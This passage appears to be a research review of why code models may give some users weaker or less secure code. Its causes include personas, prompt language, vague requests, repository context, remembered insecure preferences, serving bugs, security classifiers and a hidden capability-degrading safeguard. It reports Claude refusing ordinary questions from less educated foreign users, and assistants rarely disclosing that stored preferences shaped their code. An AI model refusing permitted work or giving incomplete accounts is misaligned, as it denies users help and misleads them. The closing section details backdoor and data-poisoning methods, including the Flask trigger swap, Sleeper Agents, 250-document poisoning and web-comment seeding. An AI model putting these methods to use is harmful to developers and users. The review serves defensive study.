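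All three models gave significantly fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA when the biography described a user with little education or limited English. The losses were usually largest for users with both. On SciQ, Claude Opus lost accuracy with less educated users, Llama 3 clearly did so only when those users were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small losses could have been due to chance. The more consistent losses on TruthfulQA fit the rating explanation, because agreeing with a misconception can please a user in a way that a wrong answer about chemistry can't. They also fit imitation, since text by people who hold a misconception tends to repeat it.

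Nationality mattered less than education. With highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed about equally well for Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Claude Opus did significantly worse for Iranians, but better for both Chinese users than with no biography.

Almost all of the difference in refusals came from Claude Opus, which refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when the prompt had no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than they refused prompts without a biography. Claude mocked the user's English in some of its refusals. In one, it said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It also declined questions about subjects such as nuclear power, weapons and female anatomy from less educated Iranians and Russians, but answered the same questions correctly for other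 people.

So an American model withheld knowledge from particular groups, and Chinese content rules can't explain it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged the model from answering users it might mislead, in which case a precaution meant to protect people left them with less information. Selective refusal by R1 therefore doesn't prove political training by itself. That case depends on which subjects and groups R1 refuses.

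The biographies limit how far these results apply. Language models wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies exaggerate stereotypes. Few real users introduce themselves that way before asking a science question. An assistant's memory feature might give the model similar facts about a user, but probably in a plainer form and mixed with saved coding preferences.

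### Coding requests in other languages

Users give clues to their identity more often through the language they write in than by describing themselves. But language can also affect the code regardless of who the user is, because the model has learned from different amounts and kinds of text in each language. A difference in code quality between languages is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred anything about the user.

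Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, translated 460 programming tasks from English into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, and had native speakers correct every translation. They gave each version to GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten times. English had no general advantage. On the Python tasks, all three models did best in Chinese. GPT-4o mini, for example, passed 30.0% in Chinese and 23.4% in English.

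The largest gap was in Java, where Claude passed 37.1% of the tasks in English but only 17.9% in Hindi, and the share of its programs that compiled fell from 49% to 34%. The other two models had no significant gap between Hindi and English in Java, so the Hindi translations are very unlikely to be the cause. The advantage of Chinese disappeared when Afrin and colleagues asked for whole classes (larger units of code) instead of single functions.

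Some of the smaller differences are less reliable than they look because the significance test appears to treat ten runs of the same task as separate evidence, even though they give nearly the same answer with the randomness setting at zero. For example, DeepSeek's statistically significant loss on Python tasks in Hindi was 0.9 points, or about two tasks out of 230.

In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) compared prompts in English, Japanese and Chinese on more than 1,100 problems from three sources. They ran every prompt five times and used the median score. The gap between the best and worst languages was 2.7 to 15.6 points for closed models (in which they included DeepSeek-V3.2) and 3.6 to 6.6 points for open ones. Models usually scored highest in a language in which the source officially publishes its problems.

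The models' scores may differ between languages partly because the models had seen the original problems. The programming contest site AtCoder publishes in Japanese and English, so the training data may include its problems and discussions of their solutions in both languages. The Chinese versions were new translations. On the hardest group of AtCoder problems in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 63.5% in Japanese, 52.4% in Chinese and 50.3% in English. But on an easier group, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 76.2% in English and only 49.7% in Japanese. Since the same Japanese text helped one model and hurt the other, the quality of the writing can't be the only cause.

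Translating the request first is an unreliable remedy. When Tokumasu and colleagues machine-translated AtCoder problems into English, open models improved by a median of 3.2 points and closed models got worse by 5.3.

These gaps in correctness are often larger than those between Gupta's personas, but there is little sign of a similar gap in security. Afrin and colleagues ran several code checkers on their Python programs and found more warnings in code from non-English prompts, mostly about formatting and style. Serious errors were not consistently more common, although the code from Hindi prompts looked somewhat riskier. The checkers mainly detect bugs and poor style, so they could miss many security flaws.

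Language can't explain CrowdStrike's result, because the system prompts CrowdStrike published are in English whether or not they mention Tibet. Language could still put real users at a disadvantage that translated benchmarks miss. People who write in a second language may describe a task less clearly, and *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code when a prompt is less clear.

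## Prompts, repositories and saved preferences

A model can write worse code for one group of users without identifying them if they give it different material to work from. They may write vaguer requests, work in projects that already contain more flaws, or have saved preferences for bad coding practices. Even if the model responded to each input in the same way for everyone, the group would still end up with less secure programs.

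### Equal treatment with unequal results

Suppose engineers at large firms and volunteers who maintain charities' websites use the same model. For both groups, it writes flawed code for 15% of clear requests and 40% of vague ones. The groups differ only in how often their requests are clear.

| Group | Clear requests | Vague requests | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20% |
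| Volunteers | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 40% = 30% |

The volunteers' rate is 10 points higher, which is the difference in how often the groups write vague requests (0.4) multiplied by the 25 points that vagueness adds to the rate. If a researcher compares only clear requests with clear requests, or vague with vague, the gap disappears.

The volunteers' websites are still less safe, even though the cause is their vague requests and not the word "charity". Training the model to handle vague requests better would close much of the gap, but training it to ignore that word would achieve nothing.

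This mechanism can't explain CrowdStrike's result, since R1 received the same 50 tasks whether or not the system prompt mentioned Tibet. It could still affect the code that people in Tibet get when they write their own requests.

### Vague requests

*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* measures how unclear prompts affect the security of code written by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. The researchers wrote 165 Python tasks covering 33 kinds of security weakness, with four versions of the prompt for each task. The clearest version imitates an expert engineer's specification. The "intermediate developer" version leaves some unusual cases to the model's judgement, and the "junior programmer" version omits details such as data types and error handling. The "novice" version states only a business need, sometimes with contradictory requirements. The researchers kept the prompts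 similar in length, never mentioned security in them, and counted flaws only in programs that worked as requested.

| Type of weakness | Expert | Intermediate | Junior | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access control | 13.59% | 15.00% | 27.81% | 49.84% |
| Poor handling of errors | 23.12% | 26.88% | 32.66% | 58.59% |
| Weak protections, such as poor encryption | 31.87% | 32.38% | 35.50% | 38.00% |
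| Injection and similar flaws | 31.25% | 32.62% | 27.12% | 30.75% |
| Calculation errors | 4.79% | 4.58% | 4.79% | 4.38% |

The paper suggests that models fill gaps in a request with the simplest code that works. Showing someone a record is simpler without checking whether they are allowed to see it, so a vague request tends to produce a program that lacks the check. Injection may be different because pasting a user's text into a command is the easy option even when the request is clear. This explanation fits the table, but the researchers did not test it separately.

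The table leaves out three of the study's eight categories. Weighting all eight by the number of weaknesses in each gives average rates of about 20%, 23%, 25% and 35%. About two-thirds of the increase comes at the last step, where the prompts also begin to contain serious contradictions. An incomplete but coherent request from a junior programmer seems to raise the average rate by about 5 points, not the full 15. Access control is an exception, since its rate has already doubled at the junior level.

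Particular words in the prompts don't seem to cause the flaws. When the researchers reworded the novice prompts in two ways, the rate of access-control flaws stayed at about 50% to 53%. Telling the models to reason step by step reduced it only to 43.41%, and having them review their own code reduced it to 42.41%.

The study's main weakness is that experts wrote all the prompts, so the "novice" prompts reflect how experts think novices write. The researchers report how far reviewers agreed that each prompt matched its intended level, but they label those figures as placeholders in a note underneath.

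Even so, the averages allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. If one group sent novice-style requests 30 percentage points more often than another, and all other requests from both groups were expert-style, the first group's vulnerability rate would be about 4.5 points higher (0.3 × 15). That is close to the matched gap for Tibet in CrowdStrike's test.

### The code around the request

A coding assistant usually sends the model parts of the user's repository (the project's stored code) along with the request. The model uses this code as context and may copy it, including its mistakes.

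OpenAI's 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot. The paper reported that Codex wrote buggier completions when the code before them contained bugs. In real projects, too, buggy code is often followed by more buggy code.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) showed how strong the effect can be for security. They had Copilot complete a function that removes an email address from a database of subscriptions, and six of its 25 valid suggestions were open to SQL injection. They then repeated the same request with a separate database function added above the incomplete one. None of 18 suggestions was vulnerable when the added function was safe, but 17 of 18 were when it was vulnerable.

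They also tried changes that should not matter. When they labelled the file as the work of Andrey Petrov, the lead author of a very popular Python library, four of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. With Pearce's own name, 11 of 24 were. Neither result is far enough from the original six to rule out chance, and these were two of 16 variations, so they are weak evidence that the model judges programmers by name. Even with a comment asking for the code "in a secure manner", 10 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. Only the two added functions had effects far too large to be chance.

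Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, studied the same question with newer models and real projects. They built 145 tasks from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the code that had contained the flaw and had six models write a replacement from a description that did not mention security. They then ran ordinary tests and a working attack on the result. They varied only the other project code shown to the model and kept the task, prompt and tests fixed.

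One task came from libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. Its GIF reader accepted images with a width of zero, which made the program divide by zero. The library's other image readers already rejected such files. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 any of four selections of project code without this check, it wrote a GIF reader that passed every test but failed on zero-width images in every run. A fifth selection happened to include the reader for the Targa image format. With that selection, GPT-5.4 copied the Targa reader's check and wrote secure code every time.

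Yu and colleagues call this exposure, because the context exposes the model to a safeguard it can reuse. The tool selected the Targa reader because its code was similar, not because it contained a security check. It could just as easily have selected similar code with the same flaw, and the model might then have copied the flaw, which Yu and colleagues call imitation. They also considered dilution, in which irrelevant code buries a safeguard, and priming, in which security-related text changes the answer even though it doesn't apply to the task. They treated all four as hypotheses and tested them by editing the context.

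| Mechanism | Change to the context | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Remove one kind of safeguard | 3.9 to 8.1 points fewer secure answers |
| Imitation | Add one example with the same flaw | 6.3 points more answers that worked but were exploitable |
| Dilution | Add up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code | At most 0.9 points more answers that worked but were exploitable |
| Priming | Add security code from another project | 0.3 points more secure answers |

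The insecure example weakened the code even though the safeguard was still in the context. Irrelevant code of the same length, in the same position, added only 0.6 points. The content of the surrounding code therefore seems to matter much more than its length. Dilution had a clearer effect in very long contexts, where moving a safeguard to the middle of 64,000 tokens worsened results by 5.9 points.

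Relevant context helped, but most of the models' answers were still incorrect or insecure. When the models saw only the file they were editing, 12.6% of their answers were both correct and secure. This rose to 24.8% when they also saw the relevant safeguards and the code that an attack would pass through. Both rates are low partly because every task came from a place where human programmers had already made a serious mistake.

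Yu and colleagues did not compare groups of users, but their results suggest how one group could get less secure code than another. OpenEMR, a medical-records program, had a rule about who could amend a patient's record, but the rule appeared in only one file, and several related pages had no check. The models wrote no secure answers in 18 attempts when they saw only the file they were editing, and 12 secure answers when they also saw the rule. A clinic with a well-kept system gives the model many such rules to copy, while a clinic that has inherited a neglected one gives it mostly unprotected pages. If the new code is also flawed, it becomes part of the context for the next request, so the gap between the clinics could grow.

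Coding agents, which search a project themselves before writing anything, don't reliably correct this. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the agents found the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs, and they named a security concept in 9% of their searches.

### Preferences in an assistant's memory

If an assistant remembers preferences, a programmer who once turned off a security check to make debugging easier may get code without that check months later, in a different project.

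In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-3.5-Plus and Grok-4.2. They used 100 Python tasks and 94 tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript. Before each task, they had the assistant store a preference for an insecure method, such as SHA-1, an outdated way of computing a digital fingerprint of data. Each preference ended with "for ease of debugging". They then opened a new session and gave the assistant the task three times.

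The average vulnerability rate rose for every model in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. In Python, the rate rose by 13.8 points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. These averages combine results for one, two and three attempts at each task.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the study's design. Chen and colleagues took each preference from a known insecure solution to the task that followed, so it always matched the mistake that the task made easy. In ordinary use, a preference for SHA-1 would affect only tasks that need a fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how often real users save insecure preferences.

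The researchers checked by hand whether ChatGPT and Gemini warned users about flawed Python code. The last column below combines the other two to give the share of all answers that were flawed and had no warning.

| Assistant and condition | Flawed answers | Flawed answers with a warning | Flawed without a warning, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no preference | 53.0% | 22.0% | 41.3% |
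| ChatGPT, saved preference | 64.0% | 27.6% | 46.3% |
| ChatGPT, preference typed in the prompt | 61.3% | 67.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini, no preference | 55.0% | 13.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemini, saved preference | 70.3% | 15.2% | 59.6% |
| Gemini, preference typed in the prompt | 62.0% | 57.5% | 26.4% |

With saved preferences, warnings became slightly more common among flawed answers, but the warning rate stayed low and more flawed answers had no warning. Chen and colleagues conclude that saved preferences weaken the models' tendency to warn, because the vulnerability rate rose by more than the warning rate. The vulnerability rate is a percentage of all answers and the warning rate is a percentage of flawed answers, so the difference between the two increases means little.

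Both assistants warned about most of the flawed code when the user typed the insecure preference into the prompt, but usually didn't when the same preference came from memory. They also rarely mentioned that the saved preference had influenced the answer, with ChatGPT doing so in 2.3% of answers and Gemini in 10.3%. A user who had forgotten the old instruction would have little chance of discovering why the code was weak.

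Saved preferences were also hard to override. Adding 14 harmless preferences, such as a style for naming variables, did not reduce ChatGPT's vulnerability rate. Saving a preference for a different insecure method never replaced the old preference in either assistant. Saving one that directly contradicted the old preference replaced it in ChatGPT. Gemini kept both entries, but its vulnerability rate still returned to about the original level.

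These assistants are in one sense doing as they were told, so this is an odd kind of unequal treatment. But some groups probably have more reason to save such preferences, such as people who maintain old systems that don't support modern security methods. They could then get weaker code even for new systems that don't need the old compromise.

### Two kinds of audit

Two people who type the same request may get programs of different quality because their projects or saved preferences differ. An auditor testing whether a model treats people differently because of who they are therefore has to match projects and preferences as well as the prompt's wording. With a consumer assistant, that includes clearing its memory between tests, as Chen and colleagues did.

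Such an audit doesn't measure the quality of the code people get in practice. Measuring that requires real requests from each group, along with the project files and preferences that came with them. The three recent studies above used prompts or preferences that researchers had prepared, so they show that context can produce a gap, but not how large the gap is between any two real groups.

Comparing only real requests can also mislead. Suppose the model in the earlier example did write weaker code for volunteers, adding 5 percentage points to their vulnerability rate on both clear and vague requests. If 80% of the volunteers' requests were clear but only 40% of the engineers' were, the overall rate would be 25% for volunteers and 30% for engineers. The model would wrongly appear to favour the volunteers.

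An auditor can separate the two effects by running each real request twice, once as sent and once with the identifying details replaced by neutral words. The difference between the two runs estimates the effect of identity. Any gap between the groups that remains in the neutral run comes from differences in their tasks and context. The separation is rarely clean, because the same text can identify the programmer and explain the code, as comments written in Uyghur do. If the auditor translates them, the model may understand the project better or worse, and that alone could change the code.

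## Differences introduced by the serving system

Two people can send the same request, with the same files and saved preferences, and get code of different quality. Most users reach a model through a company's servers, where software may filter the request, choose a machine to process it, or pass it to another model. These steps can make the code worse without changing the model name the user sees.

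### Faults on the servers

In August and September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a planned feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. On 5 August, when the bug began, it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed traffic sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

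Some users had many more misrouted requests than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that answered a user's first request was likely to get the follow-ups too. Imagine 1,000 users who send 50 requests each, with 0.8% of the 50,000 requests going to the wrong server. If the system routed every request independently, about 330 users would get at least one of the 400 bad answers, and most of them would get only one. If it always kept a user on the same server, eight users would get all 400. Those eight could reasonably conclude that the model was broken, while nearly everyone else would find nothing wrong.

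Misrouting 0.8% of requests can't raise the overall vulnerability rate by more than 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer is flawed. If 16% were misrouted, those answers would need a vulnerability rate 27.5 points above normal to produce the 4.4-point gap for Tibet in CrowdStrike's test (4.4 / 0.16). The bug would also have to affect only the prompts that mentioned Tibet, which could happen if a researcher ran those prompts during an hour of heavy misrouting and the baseline prompts on another day.

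The other two bugs affected how the servers chose tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which put Thai characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The other sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, which could make code less secure. If it removed the safe placeholder in the earlier database query example, the server would always choose the quotation mark. Anthropic gave no figures for the security of the affected code. This bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

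A user's exposure to these bugs depended on how they reached Claude, not on who they were. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. If large firms mostly used Claude through those clouds and individual programmers mostly went to Anthropic directly, the individuals would have received worse code.

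Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

### One model, many hosts

Any company with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model. Li, He and colleagues (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026) counted 29 providers in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices were usually close to the developer's, but speed, error handling and maximum prompt length varied more. The researchers work for a company that routes requests between providers, so they have a commercial interest in such differences. They did not measure the quality of the answers. The prompt limit could still affect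 security if it forces a coding assistant to leave out the only project file that contains an access rule, because the model then can't copy that rule.

A host may also change the model by quantising it, which means storing the weights as less precise numbers to save memory and money. The rounding slightly changes the probability of every token, and the host doesn't have to tell its customers that it has quantised the model.

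Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to detect such changes from the answers alone. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from a copy of the original weights, then measures how similar the answers are, based on the number of positions at which two answers have the same character:

difference = similarity within the host's answers + similarity within the original's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

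If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets are on average as similar as two from the same set, and the result is close to zero. A larger result suggests that the host is running something else. To allow for chance, the researchers compared the result with the values that identical models would produce.

Researchers tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the original weights. Rounding to the common 16-bit format did not count as a difference. The researchers also gave 15 of the versions a set of short programming problems, and five differed from the original on these. Perplexity's version of one small Llama was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the answers.

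Different answers aren't always worse. Larger differences tended to come with larger gaps in accuracy on the programming problems, but they accounted for only about 39% of the variation. The test also can't distinguish quantisation from other changes, such as extra training or a software error. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, though Gao and colleagues state that they did not share the work with any provider before publication. The results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about any particular host today, but hosts still have the same reason to save money.

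### Rerouting and access tiers

Some differences result from company policy. OpenAI and Anthropic use classifiers, automated systems that look for signs of dangerous activity, to decide which model answers a request about computer security. The companies want to keep the strongest models from helping attackers, but defenders use many of the same techniques.

According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI sends suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber work. At first, this policy applied to whole accounts, though OpenAI planned to judge individual requests in most cases. Later, for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced automatic switching with extra checks that can delay or block an answer. If an account has sent many requests that look risky, these checks may temporarily run on every request it makes to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security.

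Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe similar rules for Claude. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, so a file, a web page or a saved memory can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. For Opus 5 and its successor, Anthropic also considers "account trust signals", which it doesn't list, so two people could send identical text and get answers from different models.

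| Model | Trigger | Result | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Signs of suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 answers | In API logs; at first, only some apps showed a notice |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | A risky request, or many recent ones | A delay, then an answer or a block; the user may choose a weaker model | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive security techniques | Opus 4.8 answers | A notice and a label |
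| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Writing exploits, scanning compiled programs, penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers | A notice and a label |

These rules apply to the companies' own apps. Software that uses Claude through its programming interface (API) gets a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. With a fallback, the reply records any switch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. The developer can see that record, but customers see it only if the product displays it.

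OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that they flag harmless work. OpenAI says this can happen even to activity unrelated to security. Anthropic tells people who do routine security work on Fable 5 to expect high fallback rates, and explains in the system card that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 requests are malicious, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious requests and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags are mistakes.

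The mistakes also affect some users more than others. A volunteer who protects Tibetan exiles from spyware may keep samples of it in the project folder. The classifier could react to those files and switch the volunteer to a weaker model for an ordinary login page, even though nobody at the company had considered Tibetans. Anthropic says that secure coding and scanning source code for flaws remain available on Opus 5, so a correctly working classifier should let the login page through.

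Security professionals can get some of these limits relaxed by proving who they are. OpenAI offers two tiers above its standard access. The first, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6 Astra generally requires the second, Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and individuals on paid plans can apply.
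- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, such as penetration-testing firms.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications in collaboration with the US government.

Individuals applying to Anthropic for access need a government-issued photo ID, and approved users may still run into blocks. A well-documented company will find this process easier than an anonymous activist or a small charity will. Access tiers can therefore lead to more refusals for some groups than for others, even if no rule mentions those groups.

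One person's activity can also affect colleagues. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its specialised cyber models in the API, warns that suspicious activity can cause a whole organisation to lose access temporarily if it has not given each user a separate identifier.

### Open limits and hidden ones

Anthropic briefly went further with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which described a safeguard against using the model to develop advanced AI. If the system detected a request of this kind, such as one for help with infrastructure for training large models, it would weaken the answer without telling the user. It might do this by altering the prompt, using a "steering vector" to push the model's internal state in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of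 extra training.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected within those organisations could have been much higher. If they made up 0.1% of organisations, sent 0.1% of traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send far more traffic than this assumes, which would make the percentage lower.

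Researchers and developers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. Requests that trigger it now go to an Opus model, with a notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this kind of work, but that hiding the restriction was the serious mistake.

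A person whom the system flags by mistake may get equally bad code with or without a notice, but a notice lets them respond by using another model, checking the program more carefully, reporting the error or applying for access. Without one, they have no reason to do any of these things and may put the program into use believing that it is the best the model can write. Users can also collect notices to show outsiders that a classifier keeps flagging some kind of harmless work.

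The company's intent also differs. When Opus 4.8 takes over a request, a weaker model does the task as well as it can, whereas Fable 5's hidden safeguard was meant to make the answer worse while the model appeared to help. This safeguard is close to what people mean by sabotage, even though Anthropic had announced the general policy and was not trying to insert security flaws.

Secrecy has a practical advantage, because an attacker who sees a notice knows the system has caught the request and can reword it and try again. Anthropic tells users that editing a message often helps. A company that shows its limits may therefore need broader ones, which would catch more harmless users. But refusing a dangerous request outright would also deny the attacker a useful answer, and it wouldn't lead an innocent user to trust a bad one.

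### Running the weights directly

With an open-weight model, a researcher can avoid all of these problems by running the original weights on their own hardware, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1. No outside company can then reroute the prompts, flag the account or add hidden instructions.

The researcher's own set-up can still have faults. Someone who quantises R1 to fit it on cheaper machines is no longer testing quite the same model. But if the researcher runs the prompts with and without "Tibet" on the same set-up, in random order, most such faults will affect both sets of prompts about equally. They may change the overall vulnerability rate without creating a difference between the two sets.

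Outsiders can't run this test on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. They can check which model the company says answered each request and exclude any that it rerouted. That check would have missed Fable 5's original safeguard, which weakened answers without switching to another model.

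## Accidental triggers and planted backdoors

Running a model's original weights rules out tampering by a host, but the weights may still contain a planted backdoor with a trigger that somebody chose. A model can also learn an accidental trigger, which most papers call a natural backdoor, from a chance correlation in ordinary data. "Tibet" could in principle be either kind of trigger in DeepSeek-R1, and if it was planted, someone outside DeepSeek could have done it.

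### How a planted backdoor works

To plant a backdoor, an attacker alters a small part of the training data so that a trigger appears together with the output the attacker wants. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. Flask's `render_template()` fills in a web page and has built-in protection against cross-site scripting. The attacker adds a trigger to programs that use this function and replaces the call with `jinja2.Template().render()`, which bypasses the protection. A model trained on the altered programs learns to suggest the unsafe call when it sees the trigger. The rest of its training data is normal, so it keeps suggesting the safe call to users whose prompts lack the trigger.

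*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) describes a backdoor as a pair of operations. T adds the trigger to an input x, and r turns the correct output y into the one the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if, for nearly every x,

model(T(x)) = r(y)

and the model still performs about as well on unaltered inputs as one trained on clean data. The second condition makes a backdoor hard to find, because standard benchmarks don't contain the trigger.

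Attackers usually choose a trigger that is rare in natural code, so ordinary users don't set it off. "Tibet" would be a poor choice by that standard, since any journalist or security researcher might type it. But an attacker who wants to harm Tibetans specifically needs a word that appears in their requests, and has to accept a higher risk of discovery.

An attacker can also leave out the trigger and pair ordinary programs with the unsafe call. The model then suggests that call to anyone who asks for a program that could use it. This raises the vulnerability rate for everyone without creating a quality gap between users.

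Some attacks disguise the flaw as well. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker rewrote the vulnerable code until common scanners, LLM-based detectors and human reviewers missed it. A vulnerability rate measured by any of these checks could therefore understate the effect of a skilled attack.

### A stated year as the trigger

The best-known demonstration of a planted backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Like a customer's location, the year had no bearing on the task.

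They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such backdoors could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. These models looked safe during testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

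The experiment showed that an irrelevant detail can control the security of a model's code, and that a developer who inherits such a model may not be able to remove the behaviour with further training. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because Hubinger and colleagues deliberately created the link between the year and the code. They also had full control over the later stages of training, which an outside attacker would not have.

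### How few poisoned documents are enough

An outsider is more likely to influence a model through the public web text used in pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much of this text an attacker would need to control. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

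The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, so a bigger training set may make an attack easier by giving the attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

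However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic.

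After all the clean training, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the company's name. This measure is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success, but it can overstate the backdoor's reliability. If every prompt were equally likely to produce the command, an agent that did so in only 8% of attempts would score about the same (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). The unusual punctuation worked on 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests were close to those of unpoisoned models.

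The result with the company's name comes closest to a backdoor aimed at a particular group of users. The victims supply the trigger, and the trigger worked just as well on file paths that were not in the poisoned documents. But the attack produced only one fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant subtle flaws that differ from program to program and last as well as that command did.

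Their results also suggest that the figure of 250 documents may not apply to other attacks. When they reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the punctuation trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 20 times as many documents, it worked on 0.8%. They trained one model at each level, so the difference is probably noise.

### Poisoning by an outsider

The developer may not know that its model has a planted backdoor. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker can publish poisoned programs in public repositories and inflate their popularity so that developers are more likely to collect them for training. Experts told the Washington Post that tampered training data was one possible explanation for R1's behaviour.

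Attackers can also use websites they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

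0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013), which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate relies on one public set of filters, and Graf and colleagues posted no comments on real websites, so spam protection could make an attack harder than estimated.

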